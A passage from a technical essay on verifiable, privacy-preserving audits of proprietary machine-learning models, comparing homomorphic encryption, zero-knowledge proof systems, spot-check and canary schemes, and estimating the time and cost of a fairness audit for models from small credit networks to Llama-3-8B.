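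An auditor can limit what the provider learns by submitting all its inputs at once, announcing a single result at the end, and using a new key for every audit. If an invalid proof also counts as a failed audit, the provider would have to risk failing the audit to learn one bit. For a fairness audit, that risk seems to outweigh the gain. These precautions are less reassuring if the inputs are patient records, because the bit could be someone's diagnosis.

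Checking first still leaves some danger. Viand and colleagues criticise earlier schemes for considering only what a server learns from the check itself, when it may also see how the client reacts to the decrypted result. In the loan example, weights of 30 and −20 produced so much noise that the auditor read the wrong score. Because the provider chooses the weights in an audit, it could commit to weights like these, give a valid proof for every answer, and then watch how the auditor reacted to the wrong scores. The proof should therefore also include a range check on the weights.

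### The early systems

Many earlier designs can't handle a secret model. In one family, the client attaches a secret tag to each input, and the server computes on both the tags and the data. Only the client can make valid tags, so the provider's weights would have no tags. Viand and colleagues proposed a definition that allows secret inputs from the server, and showed how to meet it with HE, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. In theory, this is close to what an audit needs, but according to Atapoor and colleagues, the implementation took 443 seconds to prove a single multiplication of two ciphertexts, not counting the key switching and rounding that normally follow.

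Atapoor and colleagues included those steps. They made separate proofs for each prime factor of the modulus and connected them wherever an operation mixes the primes. Their system took 167 seconds to prove a three-layer network with more than 100 ciphertexts, and less than a second to check the proof. They designed it for clients who outsource a computation, and their definition of a proof doesn't require it to hide anything.

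*Verifiable FHE Bootstrapping using SNARKs* describes a 2024 attempt by Zama, which develops HE software, to prove one TFHE bootstrap. A bootstrap repeats a similar step 600 to 700 times. Proving all the steps together used up a machine's 128 GB of memory, even with toy parameters, so the researchers proved one step at a time, with each proof also confirming the previous one. This reduced memory use enough for a laptop, but the proof still took about 20 minutes on a typical cloud server. Yeoh and colleagues put it at nearly half an hour. A network in TFHE needs a bootstrap for almost every nonlinear step, so this method would have been far too slow for an audit.

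Two other systems from this period do use a committed model. In vPIN, the provider commits to its weights before the client sends an encrypted image. Riasi and colleagues tested it on a version of LeNet with 61,706 parameters. On a server with 48 cores, the proof for one image took 10,699 seconds (nearly three hours), and a single layer with 120 filters accounted for three-quarters of that time. The client checked the 2.3 MB proof in 16 seconds.

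However, vPIN protects the client's data but not the model. Its encryption supports only addition and multiplication by known numbers, so the client must help with every nonlinear step. Presumably the client decrypts the layer's output, applies ReLU and encrypts the result again. If so, the client sees the values between layers and can solve for the weights. Riasi and colleagues leave model privacy to future work and assume that the client is honest.

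*pvCNN* (2022) is closest to an audit in purpose, because it was designed for testing image networks. The developer runs the first layers on encrypted test inputs and proves that it used the committed weights. A third party then decrypts the intermediate results, runs the remaining layers unencrypted and proves that part as well. Neither proof reveals the weights, but as Riasi and colleagues point out, the third party receives part of the model and may be able to infer the test inputs from the intermediate results. PrivaDE has a similar weakness.

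### From hours to minutes

Progress since then has been fast. For their 2025 system, Cascudo and colleagues estimated 25 seconds on 48 processor threads to prove one CKKS multiplication. In 2026 they moved on to complete networks with two hidden layers, 30 inputs, two outputs and x² as the activation function. The three networks have between 48 and 192 hidden neurons, and each neuron needs one multiplication of two ciphertexts. On a single thread of a cloud server with an Intel Xeon 8488C, the range checks took

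- 1 minute 24 seconds for the network with 48 multiplications;
- 2 minutes 47 seconds for the middle one;
- 5 minutes 54 seconds for the one with 192.

By their calculation, the 2025 system would have needed at least 80 minutes for the largest network, on 48 threads.

Cascudo and colleagues measured the range checks from start to finish but estimated the rest, about 20 seconds for the middle network, from timings of its components. They have not implemented the complete verifier, and they say its running time is difficult to extrapolate from parts such as the largest range proof, which takes 1.8 seconds to check. The proofs are also long, with about 160 MiB for the part that confirms how the network's operations fit together. An older method would have needed 6.5 GiB for this part in the largest network.

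These networks are tiny by modern standards, but a real credit model could have 30 inputs and two outputs. Each run classifies 4,096 samples, so all 400 loan applications would fit in one batch and one proof would cover them all. The provider would have to use squaring as the activation function, so the audit would again test an adapted model.

*Laminate* (Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates the proof under encryption and reaches a much larger scale. It was tested on computations with 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) addition and multiplication gates. Applying the weights in one pass of BERT-Base takes roughly as many gates, but a language model also needs softmax and other steps that are harder to express as additions and multiplications. One version takes 21 to 33 times as long as the encrypted computation alone and produces proofs of 52 to 54 MB. Another takes 10 to 14 times as long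 but produces larger proofs.

In May 2026, Peshawaria and colleagues reported that earlier versions of Laminate contained an error that let a dishonest server pass off false results, and described a concrete attack. The fix made the proofs longer. An auditor that relies entirely on a new proof system could not detect an error like this, which is a good reason to include some known-answer checks as well.

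*Lasagne* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appears to take the same approach as Laminate. For a computation with about a million gates in 16 layers, the paper reports producing a 30 MB proof in 6 to 12 minutes on one processor core. An earlier system, Phalanx, took 2.27 hours and produced a proof twice as large. If the computation can process 16 values in parallel, the time for *Lasagne* falls to 4 or 5 minutes.

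Northstar, by Yeoh and colleagues, also proves that the TFHE bootstrap was computed correctly. HE software stores a polynomial in two forms: as coefficients, which it needs to check that they are small, and as values at fixed points, which make multiplication faster. A proof has to show that both forms describe the same polynomial. The system described by Zama repeated the whole conversion inside the proof, whereas Northstar compares the two forms at one random point. For example, 4 + 3X has the values 7 and 10 at X = 1 and X = 2. At the random point X = 10, the coefficients give 34, and so does the straight line through those two values. Yeoh and colleagues report that Northstar is the first system for this task to combine fast proving, fast checking and short proofs.

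Tremblay Thibault and colleagues prove only one operation, the product of a matrix and an encrypted vector. By leaving out multiplications between ciphertexts, they avoid key switching and rescaling, and they can use a prime modulus. In their experiments, the provider needed between half a second and 102 seconds, depending mainly on the size of the matrix, and the proofs were at most 250 kB long. A traditional credit score is a weighted sum, so this operation could cover the whole model. But their system makes the matrix public, and in an audit the matrix would contain the provider's secret weights.

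They wanted the client to spend less time encrypting, checking and decrypting than it would take to do the calculation itself. Peshawaria and colleagues use a similar standard. This standard makes sense for outsourcing, but an auditor couldn't do the calculation at all without the weights, so it could accept a slower check than the standard allows.

### Whether the weights are committed and hidden

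An audit needs a proof that covers the committed weights and does not reveal them. Most of these systems do not try to meet both conditions.

| System | What the proof covers | Secret, committed weights? | Does the proof hide them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viand and colleagues | Ciphertext operations | Yes, in the general design | Yes, in the general design |
| *pvCNN* | First layers on ciphertexts, the rest in the clear | Yes | Yes, but a third party receives the last layers |
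| Riasi and colleagues | Ciphertext operations, apart from the nonlinear steps | Committed, but not kept secret from the client | No |
| Atapoor and colleagues | Ciphertext operations | No, designed for outsourcing | Not required |
| Zama | One TFHE bootstrap | No, a public operation | No weights involved |
| Cascudo and colleagues | Ciphertext operations in CKKS | Supports committed values | Not yet |
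| Peshawaria and colleagues | The hidden calculation | No, designed for outsourcing | Not a stated aim |
| *Lasagne* | The hidden calculation | No, designed for computation on a client's encrypted data | Not a stated aim |
| Yeoh and colleagues | One TFHE bootstrap | No, a public operation | No weights involved, but can hide other secret values |
| Tremblay Thibault and colleagues | One matrix product on ciphertexts | No, the matrix is public | Nothing to hide |

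The system by Cascudo and colleagues seems the easiest to adapt because it already lets the provider commit to unencrypted values used in the computation, and a model's weights are such values. Cascudo and colleagues mention a server with a proprietary model as a future use and expect standard techniques to suffice. Those techniques would have to hide the weights in two places.

A SNARK proof is short, but it doesn't automatically hide the model's weights. During a check like the one above, the provider may have to reveal random combinations of values that depend on the weights. Each gives the auditor another equation, and over many proofs the auditor could collect enough equations to recover the weights. To prevent this, the provider can commit to random numbers beforehand and add them to everything it reveals, in a way that keeps the check valid. Yeoh and colleagues describe an optional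 version of Northstar that does this.

The other is the returned ciphertext, which the provider has to scramble for circuit privacy. The proof has to cover this step too, including the size of the random error the provider adds. In the loan example, an honest provider's error of −31 turned 507 into 476, which still rounds to a score of 5. If nobody checked the size, a provider could add an "error" of 600 and raise an applicant's score from −5 to 1, turning a refusal into an approval. Cascudo and colleagues' 2025 estimate of 25 seconds included adding such an error after the multiplication.

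### Deeper models

The 2026 networks by Cascudo and colleagues have a multiplicative depth of 2, compared with 7 for LeNet and 20 for the ResNet-20 that Chielle and colleagues adapted. Deeper networks need a larger modulus, so each ciphertext operation also takes longer to prove.

Language models also need hundreds or thousands of bootstraps. Atapoor and colleagues say their method could handle bootstrapping in theory, but their experiments didn't include it. The systems that prove a complete bootstrap work for TFHE, not CKKS. So nobody has yet measured a proof of the ciphertext operations for a model anywhere near as large as those HE can now run in seconds on a graphics processor.

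## Can spot checks replace a full proof?

An auditor may not need a full proof for every answer if it hides canaries, which are test inputs whose correct answers it already knows, among the encrypted inputs. The provider can't read the inputs, so it can't simply answer the canaries honestly and falsify the rest.

Suppose the provider falsifies a share f of all answers, and a check is as likely to be among them as any other input. With k checks, the canary formula then gives a detection probability of

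1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of answers falsified | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% (two of 400) | 598 | 919 |

Because the provider can't read the applications, it has to change its answers by a rule. A crude rule would add a large number to every encrypted score. In the loan audit, this would turn all 258 refusals into approvals and remove the gap, but three checks would catch it about 96% of the time. The more lenient model for group 0 changes only two decisions, so catching it with 95% probability would take about 600 checks.

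The auditor is much more likely to detect the lenient model if it receives scores instead of decisions. The lenient model gives nearly everyone in group 0 a slightly different score, even where the decision stays the same. About half of the checks would then show a discrepancy, so five checks would give a 97% chance of detection. However, exact scores reveal more about the weights. The provider could also change only the scores near the cut-off, although it would have to test under encryption whether each score is near it, which uses more depth.

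### Checks inside the ciphertext

A check normally takes as much computation as a real input. In *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics* (2022), Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues put the checks in the same ciphertext as the real message. Their software library, VERITAS, presented in 2024, offers two ways to do this.

In one spot-check method, replication, the auditor fills half of a group of slots with copies of the real input and the other half, at secret positions, with random check values. For example, in a group of eight slots, slots 2, 5, 6 and 8 could hold the checks, and the provider would apply the loan formula 3 × income − 2 × debt − 1 to every slot.

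| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Debt | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score | 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 | −5 | 16 | 5 | 6 |

The auditor accepts the score of 5 only if all four copies agree and all four checks are right. A provider that guesses blindly which four slots to change has a 1 in 70 chance of success. With the 64 slots that Chatel and colleagues use in their experiments, the chance is about 1 in 2 × 10^18.

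The other method needs fewer copies. The auditor chooses a secret point, say 2, and random check values of 10 for the income and 7 for the debt. It encodes the income as 4 + 3X, which equals the real value, 4, at X = 0 and the check value, 10, at X = 2. The debt becomes 3 + 2X. Applying the loan formula to these polynomials gives 5 + 5X. This equals the real score, 5, at X = 0 and 15 at X = 2, which matches the formula's result for the check values, 3 × 10 − 2 × 7 − 1. But multiplying two encrypted values produces a longer polynomial, which takes more ciphertexts.

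Chatel and colleagues report an overhead of less than three times plain homomorphic encryption (HE) for some tasks. With the polynomial method, the server needed 6 seconds instead of 1.9 to predict disease risk from genetic data. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, replication added almost nothing to the server's 13 seconds because the ciphertexts had unused slots. The overhead was much larger for deep computations. A search with a multiplicative depth of 7 took 30 seconds with plain HE, 1,500 with replication and 2,500 with polynomials.

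VERITAS supports BFV and BGV but not CKKS, which most large encrypted networks use. It also assumes that the server never learns whether a check succeeded. Either the client or a helper that doesn't collude with the server must apply the function to the check values. In the genetic example, the user can verify the result without seeing the weights, but a medical institution supplies the encrypted weights and a separate server does the computing, whereas in an audit the provider does both.

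Cheon and Jang (2025), in *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption*, showed that a server can forge both VERITAS encodings under fully homomorphic encryption. Auditors therefore can't rely on VERITAS against a provider determined to cheat.

Encryption prevents the provider from seeing which values are checks, but the provider's computation can still depend on those values, just as the lenient model's depended on the applicant's group. An auditor should therefore use checks that the provider couldn't pick out even if it could read them. Complete loan applications from the same source as the real ones come close to this standard, as long as the provider doesn't already have them in its records. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for networks of independent computers that run language models, similarly makes verification requests look the same as customers' requests, so the computers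 can't be honest only when they are being checked.

### Sentinel tokens

Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, start with a language model that already runs on hidden inputs and add checks to the prompt. The simpler of their two protocols has five steps:

1. A trusted party runs the model on many sequences of three tokens and publishes the logits, which are the model's scores for every possible next token.
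2. The user picks one of these sequences at random and inserts its tokens, called sentinels, at random positions in the prompt.
3. The user changes the attention mask, which controls which tokens can influence one another, so that the sentinels affect only each other and the real answer stays the same.
4. The provider runs the model on the hidden prompt and mask, and returns logits for every position.
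5. The user compares the sentinels' logits with the published ones.

Logits identify a model precisely. Pal and colleagues added up the absolute differences between two sets of logits. Honest runs of the same model differed by at most about 11, while one further training step produced a difference of at least 471, and converting a Llama model to 8 bits produced one of at least 3,499. They recommend a threshold of 15 to 20, but they measured the honest differences on unencrypted models. Errors from rounding and approximation in an encrypted run could easily exceed that threshold, so the published logits would probably have to come from the adapted model.

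The protocol has a weakness that matters more in an audit than in ordinary use. A provider that skips one token of a 100-token prompt avoids all three sentinels about 97% of the time. Pal and colleagues point out that this saves very little computation, but a provider under audit wants to change the answer, not save money. The answer depends on the logits at the last position, so a provider that runs the right model and alters only those logits has the same 97% chance of escaping detection. Pal and colleagues advise against using this protocol alone with two-party methods, which let the provider handle each position separately. HE may not be much safer, because the provider usually knows which slots hold which position.

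Their second protocol adds a secret disturbance, one of 100 possibilities, to the numbers that represent the prompt. A small classifier must then recognise the disturbance in the model's final internal values at every position. The classifier was right about 99% of the time, so their formula implies that an honest provider would fail the check on a 128-token prompt about 72% of the time. The check also seems better at showing that the provider processed every token than at showing that it did not alter the result, because a small change to the final values might change the decision while leaving the disturbance recognisable.

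The checks add very little work. Pal and colleagues ran the second protocol on Llama-2-7B with SIGMA, an existing two-party system, and needed 22 seconds to produce one token. A full zero-knowledge proof with zkLLM took 370 seconds. The inputs stay private as long as the two parties running SIGMA don't collude. Unlike zkLLM's guarantee, the second protocol's guarantee depends on the accuracy of a classifier.

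For an audit, the bigger problem is that Pal and colleagues assume public weights. The simpler protocol gives the user tens of thousands of scores per position. The second gives the user the model's final internal values to run through the last layer, which requires that layer's weights. A provider that wants to keep its model secret is unlikely to agree to either.

### Opening part of the computation

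The method by Anchuri and colleagues needs no known answers, because the client checks some of the steps that led to an answer. After the provider has committed to its weights,

1. it runs the model and sends the answer with a commitment to every intermediate value;
2. the client picks a random path through the network, with one neuron per layer, from the output back to the input;
3. the provider reveals the values and weights that feed into each neuron on the path;
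4. the client recalculates those neurons.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking a single random neuron. But similar models differ mainly in their later layers, so a neuron from an early layer would often look right even if the answer was false. A path of neurons from the input to the answer always includes some from the later layers.

For Llama-2-7B, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the intermediate values, while a zkLLM proof took 388 seconds on the same machine. The client's check took 12 milliseconds. The spot-check proof was larger than the zkLLM proof, at about 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB, because it includes some of the weights.

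The small loan network from the hybrid example shows how a provider could cheat. Its first layer produced the values 5 and 0. Suppose the score is the first value plus twice the second, minus 6. The correct score is −1, which means a refusal. If the provider claims that the values were 5 and 1, the score becomes 1, which means an approval. The last step follows correctly from the false values, so the client notices the fraud only if the path it checks goes through the second neuron.

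In a layer with N neurons, a single path has a 1 in N chance of finding one false value. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 values per token in its main layers, so a 95% chance of finding it would take about 12,300 paths. At 3.4 MB each, these paths would total about 42 GB, three times the size of the model's 16-bit weights, although the paths would overlap.

Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their main guarantee, against substituted models, also assumes that the provider honestly reports the substitute's intermediate values. In their experiments, the test could distinguish Llama-2-7B from its chat version, and three methods of forging intermediate values failed in millions of attempts. They also state that the guarantee covers any kind of cheating if the model has only two possible outputs. That is hard to reconcile with the loan example, where the only outputs are approval and refusal.

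This protocol does not keep the inputs private, because the server reads the query. Anchuri and colleagues suggest hiding the opened values with a zero-knowledge proof for the path alone, which would protect the model but not the query. With HE, the intermediate values would be ciphertexts, so the provider would have to prove the selected steps with the slower methods for encrypted computation.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of sampled proofs for language models, those that cover whole requests and those that cover parts of each request. The better choice depends on how the provider cheats. Suppose a model has 32 layers and the auditor can request 1,600 layer proofs for 400 answers. The auditor could have the provider prove 50 complete answers, or four random layers of every answer. If the provider falsified two answers by tampering with one layer in each, the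 auditor would catch it about 23% of the time with either plan. If the provider produced those two answers with a model that differs in every layer, the auditor would always catch it by checking random layers, but still only about 23% of the time by checking complete answers.

### Where the known answers come from

Without the weights, the auditor can't compute known answers itself, so it needs another source.

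The auditor could query the provider's public service before the audit, as with ordinary canaries. This takes little effort and also tests whether the committed model is the one customers use. But a public service often returns only decisions, so the auditor would need hundreds of checks to find a subtle change. Encryption doesn't fully solve the problem of logged queries, because the provider could in principle compare each encrypted input with its logs. An adapted model can still cause false alarms.

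A better source of check values is a small number of fully proved answers. The auditor collects all the private answers, then reveals a few randomly chosen inputs. The provider runs the committed model on these inputs without encryption and gives an ordinary zero-knowledge proof of each result. The auditor then compares each result with the private answer. Any of the 400 applications could have been chosen, so the provider couldn't have treated the checked ones differently. Chatel and colleagues likewise allow outside help with the check values once the server has committed to its result.

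*IMMACULATE* (2026) follows the same order for language models but doesn't hide the inputs. The provider commits to a confidential model and, with each response, to the logits used to generate it. An auditor poses as an ordinary user, receives a response, then reveals itself and immediately requests a proof.

If the auditor receives only decisions, it would have to reveal 311 of the 400 applications for a 95% chance of finding at least one of two false answers. If it receives scores, revealing five applications would be enough to catch the lenient model. Even for Llama-2-7B, five proofs at zkLLM's speed would take only about half an hour. The proofs must cover the same adapted model as the private test, and the auditor has to allow for some noise in the scores. The revealed inputs are also no longer secret. An auditor that can't reveal patient records or hazardous questions could add harmless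 substitutes and reveal only those, but the substitutes would have to resemble the sensitive inputs closely.

The third possibility is a trusted reference run, in which a third party that both sides trust receives the weights, verifies that they match the commitment and runs the model on the check inputs. This gives exact scores without any proofs, and the auditor never sees the weights. However, the provider has to trust the third party with its model, and the auditor has to trust the third party not to pass on the check inputs before the test is over.

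For most audits, the proved answers seem the best choice because they come from the committed model and require no additional trusted party. A few public queries would still help compare the tested model with the one customers get.

### What a rational provider would still risk

Chatel and colleagues assume a server that cheats only if it is almost certain to get away with it. A real company might accept some risk. Suppose it gains G by passing an audit dishonestly and loses P if it is caught, and the chance of detection is p. Cheating then pays if

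(1 − p) × G > p × P

To deter the provider, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain if the chance of detection is 10%, but only equal to the gain if the chance is 50%.

Anchuri and colleagues argue that a low chance of detection per query can be enough, because penalties are severe and a provider that cheats routinely will eventually be caught. This argument is convincing for a service that cheats by answering millions of requests with a cheaper model. It is less convincing for an audit, because an audit may have only a few hundred inputs and a provider that expects to fail has less to lose by cheating.

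If the auditor compares scores, a few checks would expose a provider that had replaced the whole model. The provider might still risk a rule that changes only a few decisions near the cut-off. The provider could also refuse to prove an answer once it sees which inputs the auditor has chosen, so the auditor should count a refusal as a failed check.

The provider can also blame small deviations on rounding, which makes them attractive. If the auditor allows for rounding by tolerating one mismatch in 50 checks, its chance of catching a provider that falsifies 1% of the answers drops from 39% to 9%. Both sides can avoid the need for this allowance by agreeing before the audit on the exact adapted model and on how far an honest score may deviate.

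## What would a complete private audit cost?

The running time of a private audit is roughly the time per private answer times the number of answers, so the auditor has to choose the sample size first.

### How many inputs the audit needs

The formula that Godinot and colleagues use for the provider's margin γ also gives a sample size. Solved for the number of inputs per group, it reads

n = 2 ln(4/δ) / γ²

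Here γ is the largest error in the parity gap that the auditor will accept, and δ is the probability of a larger error. With both at 0.05, n is 2 × 4.382 / 0.0025, or 3,506 per group and 7,012 in all. If the tolerance is 0.10, a bank with a true gap below 0.05 passes with a probability of at least 95%, and a bank with a true gap above 0.15 fails with a probability of at least 95%. A bank with a gap between those values may pass or fail.

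Extra precision requires many more inputs because the number needed grows with 1/γ². The bank in the loan example missed the tolerance by 0.01. To detect a difference that small, the auditor would need about 175,000 inputs, and every total below would be 25 times as large.

The formula is also conservative because it holds for any approval rates and adds the risks for the two groups as if they never overlapped. A normal approximation gives 769 inputs per group for the same margin and risk, even in the worst case of approval rates near one half. An auditor willing to rely on it could divide the totals by about 4.6. The figures below use the 7,012 inputs, which come with a guarantee.

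### The price with a candidate set

Godinot and colleagues timed VeriSimplePIR, the retrieval scheme in their protocol, on tables of several sizes. On the smallest, 128 KiB, one query took 1.09 milliseconds and 8.2 KiB of traffic, so fetching 7,012 decisions would take about 8 seconds and 56 MiB. A 128 KiB table can hold about a million yes-or-no decisions, so fetching 7,012 of them would take the same time and traffic even if the candidate set were far larger than the auditor is likely to want.

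These measurements leave out the hint, the auditor's preparations and the labelling of the candidate set. If that set is twice the size of the audit set, the provider has to run its unencrypted model 14,024 times to label it. At the speeds that Jayashankar and colleagues measured on one B200 GPU, this would take 70 seconds for BERT-Base and just under five minutes for Llama-3-8B. Labelling a million candidates with Llama-3-8B would take about six hours.

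### The price of private inference

For homomorphic encryption (HE) alone, the table below mostly uses times that Jayashankar and colleagues measured on one B200 at 128-bit security, where the best known attack would take about 2^128 steps. The exceptions are the credit network by Kern and colleagues, which takes about a second per applicant, and ResNet-50, which takes 56 seconds per photograph with NeuJeans. Those two times come from other machines, so they are only loosely comparable with the rest.

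For hybrid protocols, *Jaguar* (2026) reports 25.55 seconds and 962 MiB for ResNet-50, on processors with wide vector instructions and a local network. *EncFormer* reports 2.1 minutes and 2.2 GB for BERT-Base, on an A100 GPU and a 1 Gbps connection with a 0.3 millisecond delay. *EncFormer* assumes that both sides are semi-honest, as does Cheetah, which *Jaguar* uses as a baseline.

The proof time comes from the middle one of the three small networks that Cascudo and colleagues tested. Proving a batch of 4,096 applicants took a little over three minutes on one processor thread, also at 128-bit security. The 7,012 inputs would need two such batches.

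The table multiplies these results out for the whole audit. A dash means that no recent measurement fits the cell.

| Model | HE alone | Hybrid protocol | Full proof of the HE run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small credit network | 1.9 hours | – | 6 minutes, partly estimated |
| ResNet-20 | 53 minutes | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | 4.5 days | 2.1 days | – |
| BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 2.3 days | 10 days | – |
| Llama-3-8B, first token only | 20 days | – | – |

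The proof for the credit network appears faster than the encrypted run only because Kern and colleagues processed one applicant at a time. The six-minute figure also excludes the time for the encrypted run and for adding the missing protection for the weights. The part of the proof that confirms how the operations fit together would total more than 300 MiB over two batches.

For small neural networks, secret sharing without HE may be fast enough. *Federated Inference* (2026) measured 72 to 131 milliseconds for a small network split between two parties. At that speed, the audit would take 8 to 15 minutes. This is a lower bound, because the measurement left out the connection between the parties.

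Protecting against a party that tampers with its shares takes longer. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* reports that AlexNet, an older image network, takes 61.72 seconds per photograph on a local network and 113.20 seconds over a long-distance one. At those speeds, the audit would take five days locally or nine days over the long-distance network. These times cover only the online phase, and the protocol needs a third machine whose operator follows the rules. The auditor would also need a separate check that the provider entered the committed weights.

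### The missing proofs

Any estimate of the proving time for the four larger models is a very rough guess. The largest ciphertexts in the BERT-Base run by Jayashankar and colleagues are about 85 times the size of those in the networks by Cascudo and colleagues. If proving time grew in proportion, multiplying two ciphertexts would take more than two and a half minutes on one thread, instead of about two seconds. The run has 997 bootstraps, and each involves at least ten such multiplications. On that guess, the proof for a single applicant would take more than two weeks on one thread, and the audit has 7,012 applicants. More threads would shorten the wait, but not enough to make this realistic today.

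Spot checks with ordinary zero-knowledge proofs take much less time. An auditor that sees only decisions needs about 600 proved answers to detect a falsified share of 0.5%. Even that many would take less than three days at zkLLM's speed for Llama-2-7B, a modest addition to the 20 days of encrypted computation for a model of similar size.

### An audit is a batch job

Most research on private inference focuses on returning a single answer faster. An auditor with a fixed list of 7,012 inputs cares only about when the whole list is finished, so the provider should use its machines differently.

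Jayashankar and colleagues can spread one input over eight B200s, which reduces the time for BERT-Base from 28.3 to 8.8 seconds. At that speed the audit would take 17 hours. But the eight GPUs are only 3.2 times as fast as one, because they spend part of the time exchanging data. If each GPU processed its own eighth of the list instead, the audit would take about 7 hours. For ResNet-20, the same change would reduce the total from 35 minutes to 7. Llama-3-8B would gain less, perhaps nothing, because its encoded weights don't fit in a GPU's memory and all eight GPUs would have to fetch them from the same server at once.

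Packing many applicants into one ciphertext helps most when each applicant has little data. A single loan application with 30 features would leave nearly all of a ciphertext's slots empty. Cascudo and colleagues fill them with 4,096 applicants, so their three-minute proof takes about 46 milliseconds per applicant. An auditor who accepted the normal approximation would need only 1,538 inputs, which fit in a single batch.

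A text for BERT-Base, by contrast, consists of 98,304 numbers and fills three ciphertexts on its own. Zhang and colleagues pack 256 texts into 768 ciphertexts, still three per text. Their batching avoids many rotations but can't reduce the number of ciphertexts that need bootstrapping. At their 141 seconds per text on one H200, the audit would take nearly 12 days, five times as long as with the single-input software of Jayashankar and colleagues. Fast bootstrapping evidently matters more than a full batch for a model of this size.

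In hybrid protocols, batching mainly reduces the time spent waiting for messages. *Beyond Latency* (2026), which compares HE with two-party computation, measures the throughput of the two-party methods in batches of 128, because all 128 inputs can share the same message exchanges. Over a long-distance connection with a delay of 80 milliseconds per round trip, *EncFormer*'s roughly 3,400 round trips per text add up to more than four and a half minutes of waiting. If 128 texts shared those round trips, the wait would fall to about two seconds per text, provided the machines had enough memory for the whole batch.

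Batching doesn't shrink the messages. Auditing BERT-Base with *EncFormer* would still generate about 15 TB of traffic, and auditing ResNet-50 with *Jaguar* would generate about 7 TB. Sending 15 TB takes a day and a half at 1 Gbps and two weeks at 100 Mbps. With HE alone, the auditor would upload at most 0.7 TB of ciphertexts for BERT-Base.

One-off steps, such as uploading the keys and checking shared weights against the commitment, add little at this scale. Even 50 GB of keys comes to about 7 MB per input across 7,012 inputs.

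### Generated text

The Llama figure in the table covers only a one-token answer. For a longer answer, the provider has to run the model again for every token, since each depends on the ones before it. Ordinary systems save time by keeping intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache. *Cachemir* (2026) does the same under encryption, which made generation 28 to 39 times faster in its tests. One token from Llama-3-8B still took 1.61 minutes on a GPU. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take more than five hours, and 7,012 such answers would take more than four years.

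An audit might be faster than that figure suggests. *Cachemir* attributes 78% of the generation time outside bootstrapping to multiplications by the weights, which are slow because a single token leaves many slots unused. An auditor with thousands of prompts could fill those slots with tokens from other prompts. If this made the audit ten times faster, which is only a guess, it would still take about five months.

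A smaller audit may be better. An investigator would wait about four and a half days for 20 answers of 200 tokens each, which may be acceptable for a serious complaint, but 20 answers are far too few to measure a parity gap.

### What faster hardware relieves

Hardware can speed up the arithmetic, the movement of data through memory or the communication between the parties. When one of these gets faster, another often becomes the bottleneck.

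*AscendFHE* (2026) concentrates on arithmetic. It moves the most demanding polynomial operations to the matrix units of an Ascend 910B3 processor, which cuts a bootstrap from 870 to 189 milliseconds. Complete models sped up much less, by a factor of 2.0 for ResNet-20, 1.7 for BERT-Base and 1.6 for Llama-3-8B, so they must spend much of their running time on operations that gained less. At 626 seconds per text, the BERT-Base audit would take 51 days on this processor. Llama-3-8B took 48,814 seconds, about 200 times as long as on a B200 with the software of Jayashankar and colleagues, and its audit would take nearly eleven years. An estimate of the running time of private inference is therefore of little use unless it specifies the processor and software.

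*High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026) reports the fastest bootstrap among these results, taking 6.10 milliseconds for 32,768 values on one RTX PRO 6000. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 14.5 milliseconds on a B200, but the faster bootstrap leaves room for only one multiplication before the next bootstrap, compared with 18 levels for theirs, and keeps 7.4 bits of precision instead of about 20. With 7.4 bits, scores close to a cut-off could easily end up on the wrong side, so an auditor should check how many decisions change before using the faster bootstrap.

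At 14.5 milliseconds each, the 997 bootstraps take about half the time of the BERT-Base run. For Llama-3-8B, the share is about a third, and memory becomes a bigger problem. Jayashankar and colleagues keep the keys on the GPU and load each layer's weights shortly before they are used. They also combine many small operations into one program, which avoids writing values to memory and reading them back after every step. That change alone made the software 2.9 times as fast on average.

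On a fast local network, arithmetic can matter more than traffic even in a hybrid protocol. Rhombus, a competitor of *Jaguar*, sends 750 MiB for ResNet-50 instead of 962, but it is only 1.25 times as fast as Cheetah on such a network, while *Jaguar* is 3.72 times as fast. Over a long-distance connection, *Jaguar* is 2.77 times as fast as Cheetah. *OptiPrime* (2026) addresses both arithmetic and traffic with an accelerator designed together with its protocol, including a unit that compresses messages. It took 2 to 30% as long as protocols on ordinary processors over a local network, and 3 to 56% as long over a long-distance one, where the connection takes up more of the total time.

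Changing who has to be trusted can save more time than using a faster chip. *FuseFSS* (2026) ran BERT-Base between two servers in 3.36 seconds on a local network and 9.94 seconds over a longer-distance one, so the audit would take between 7 and 19 hours. These times exclude preparing the special keys that the servers need in advance of each run. A provider and an auditor would have to agree on someone to generate the keys or take longer to generate them jointly.

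The simulated HE chips might reduce the totals further if someone builds them, but none of this hardware speeds up the proof. Cascudo and colleagues note that one of the proof's main steps, a repeated summation check, would be easy to run in parallel, so spreading the proof over many cores or a GPU seems the most obvious next improvement.

### Who pays

Godinot and colleagues assume that a regulator can impose an audit protocol on a provider as long as it requires a reasonable amount of computation. With HE alone, the provider does nearly all of that computation. In a hybrid protocol, the auditor also needs capable machines that stay connected for the whole audit, which could be an obstacle for a small regulator or a group of users.

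The computing cost is fairly small. At an assumed rental price of $5 an hour for a B200, the audit under HE alone would cost about $5 for ResNet-20, $275 for BERT-Base and $2,350 for the first-token test of Llama-3-8B. Staff time would probably cost more. Someone has to fit the polynomials, choose the packing and measure how far the adapted model departs from the original, and the running times don't include that work. A provider that audits the same model every year could reuse most of it.

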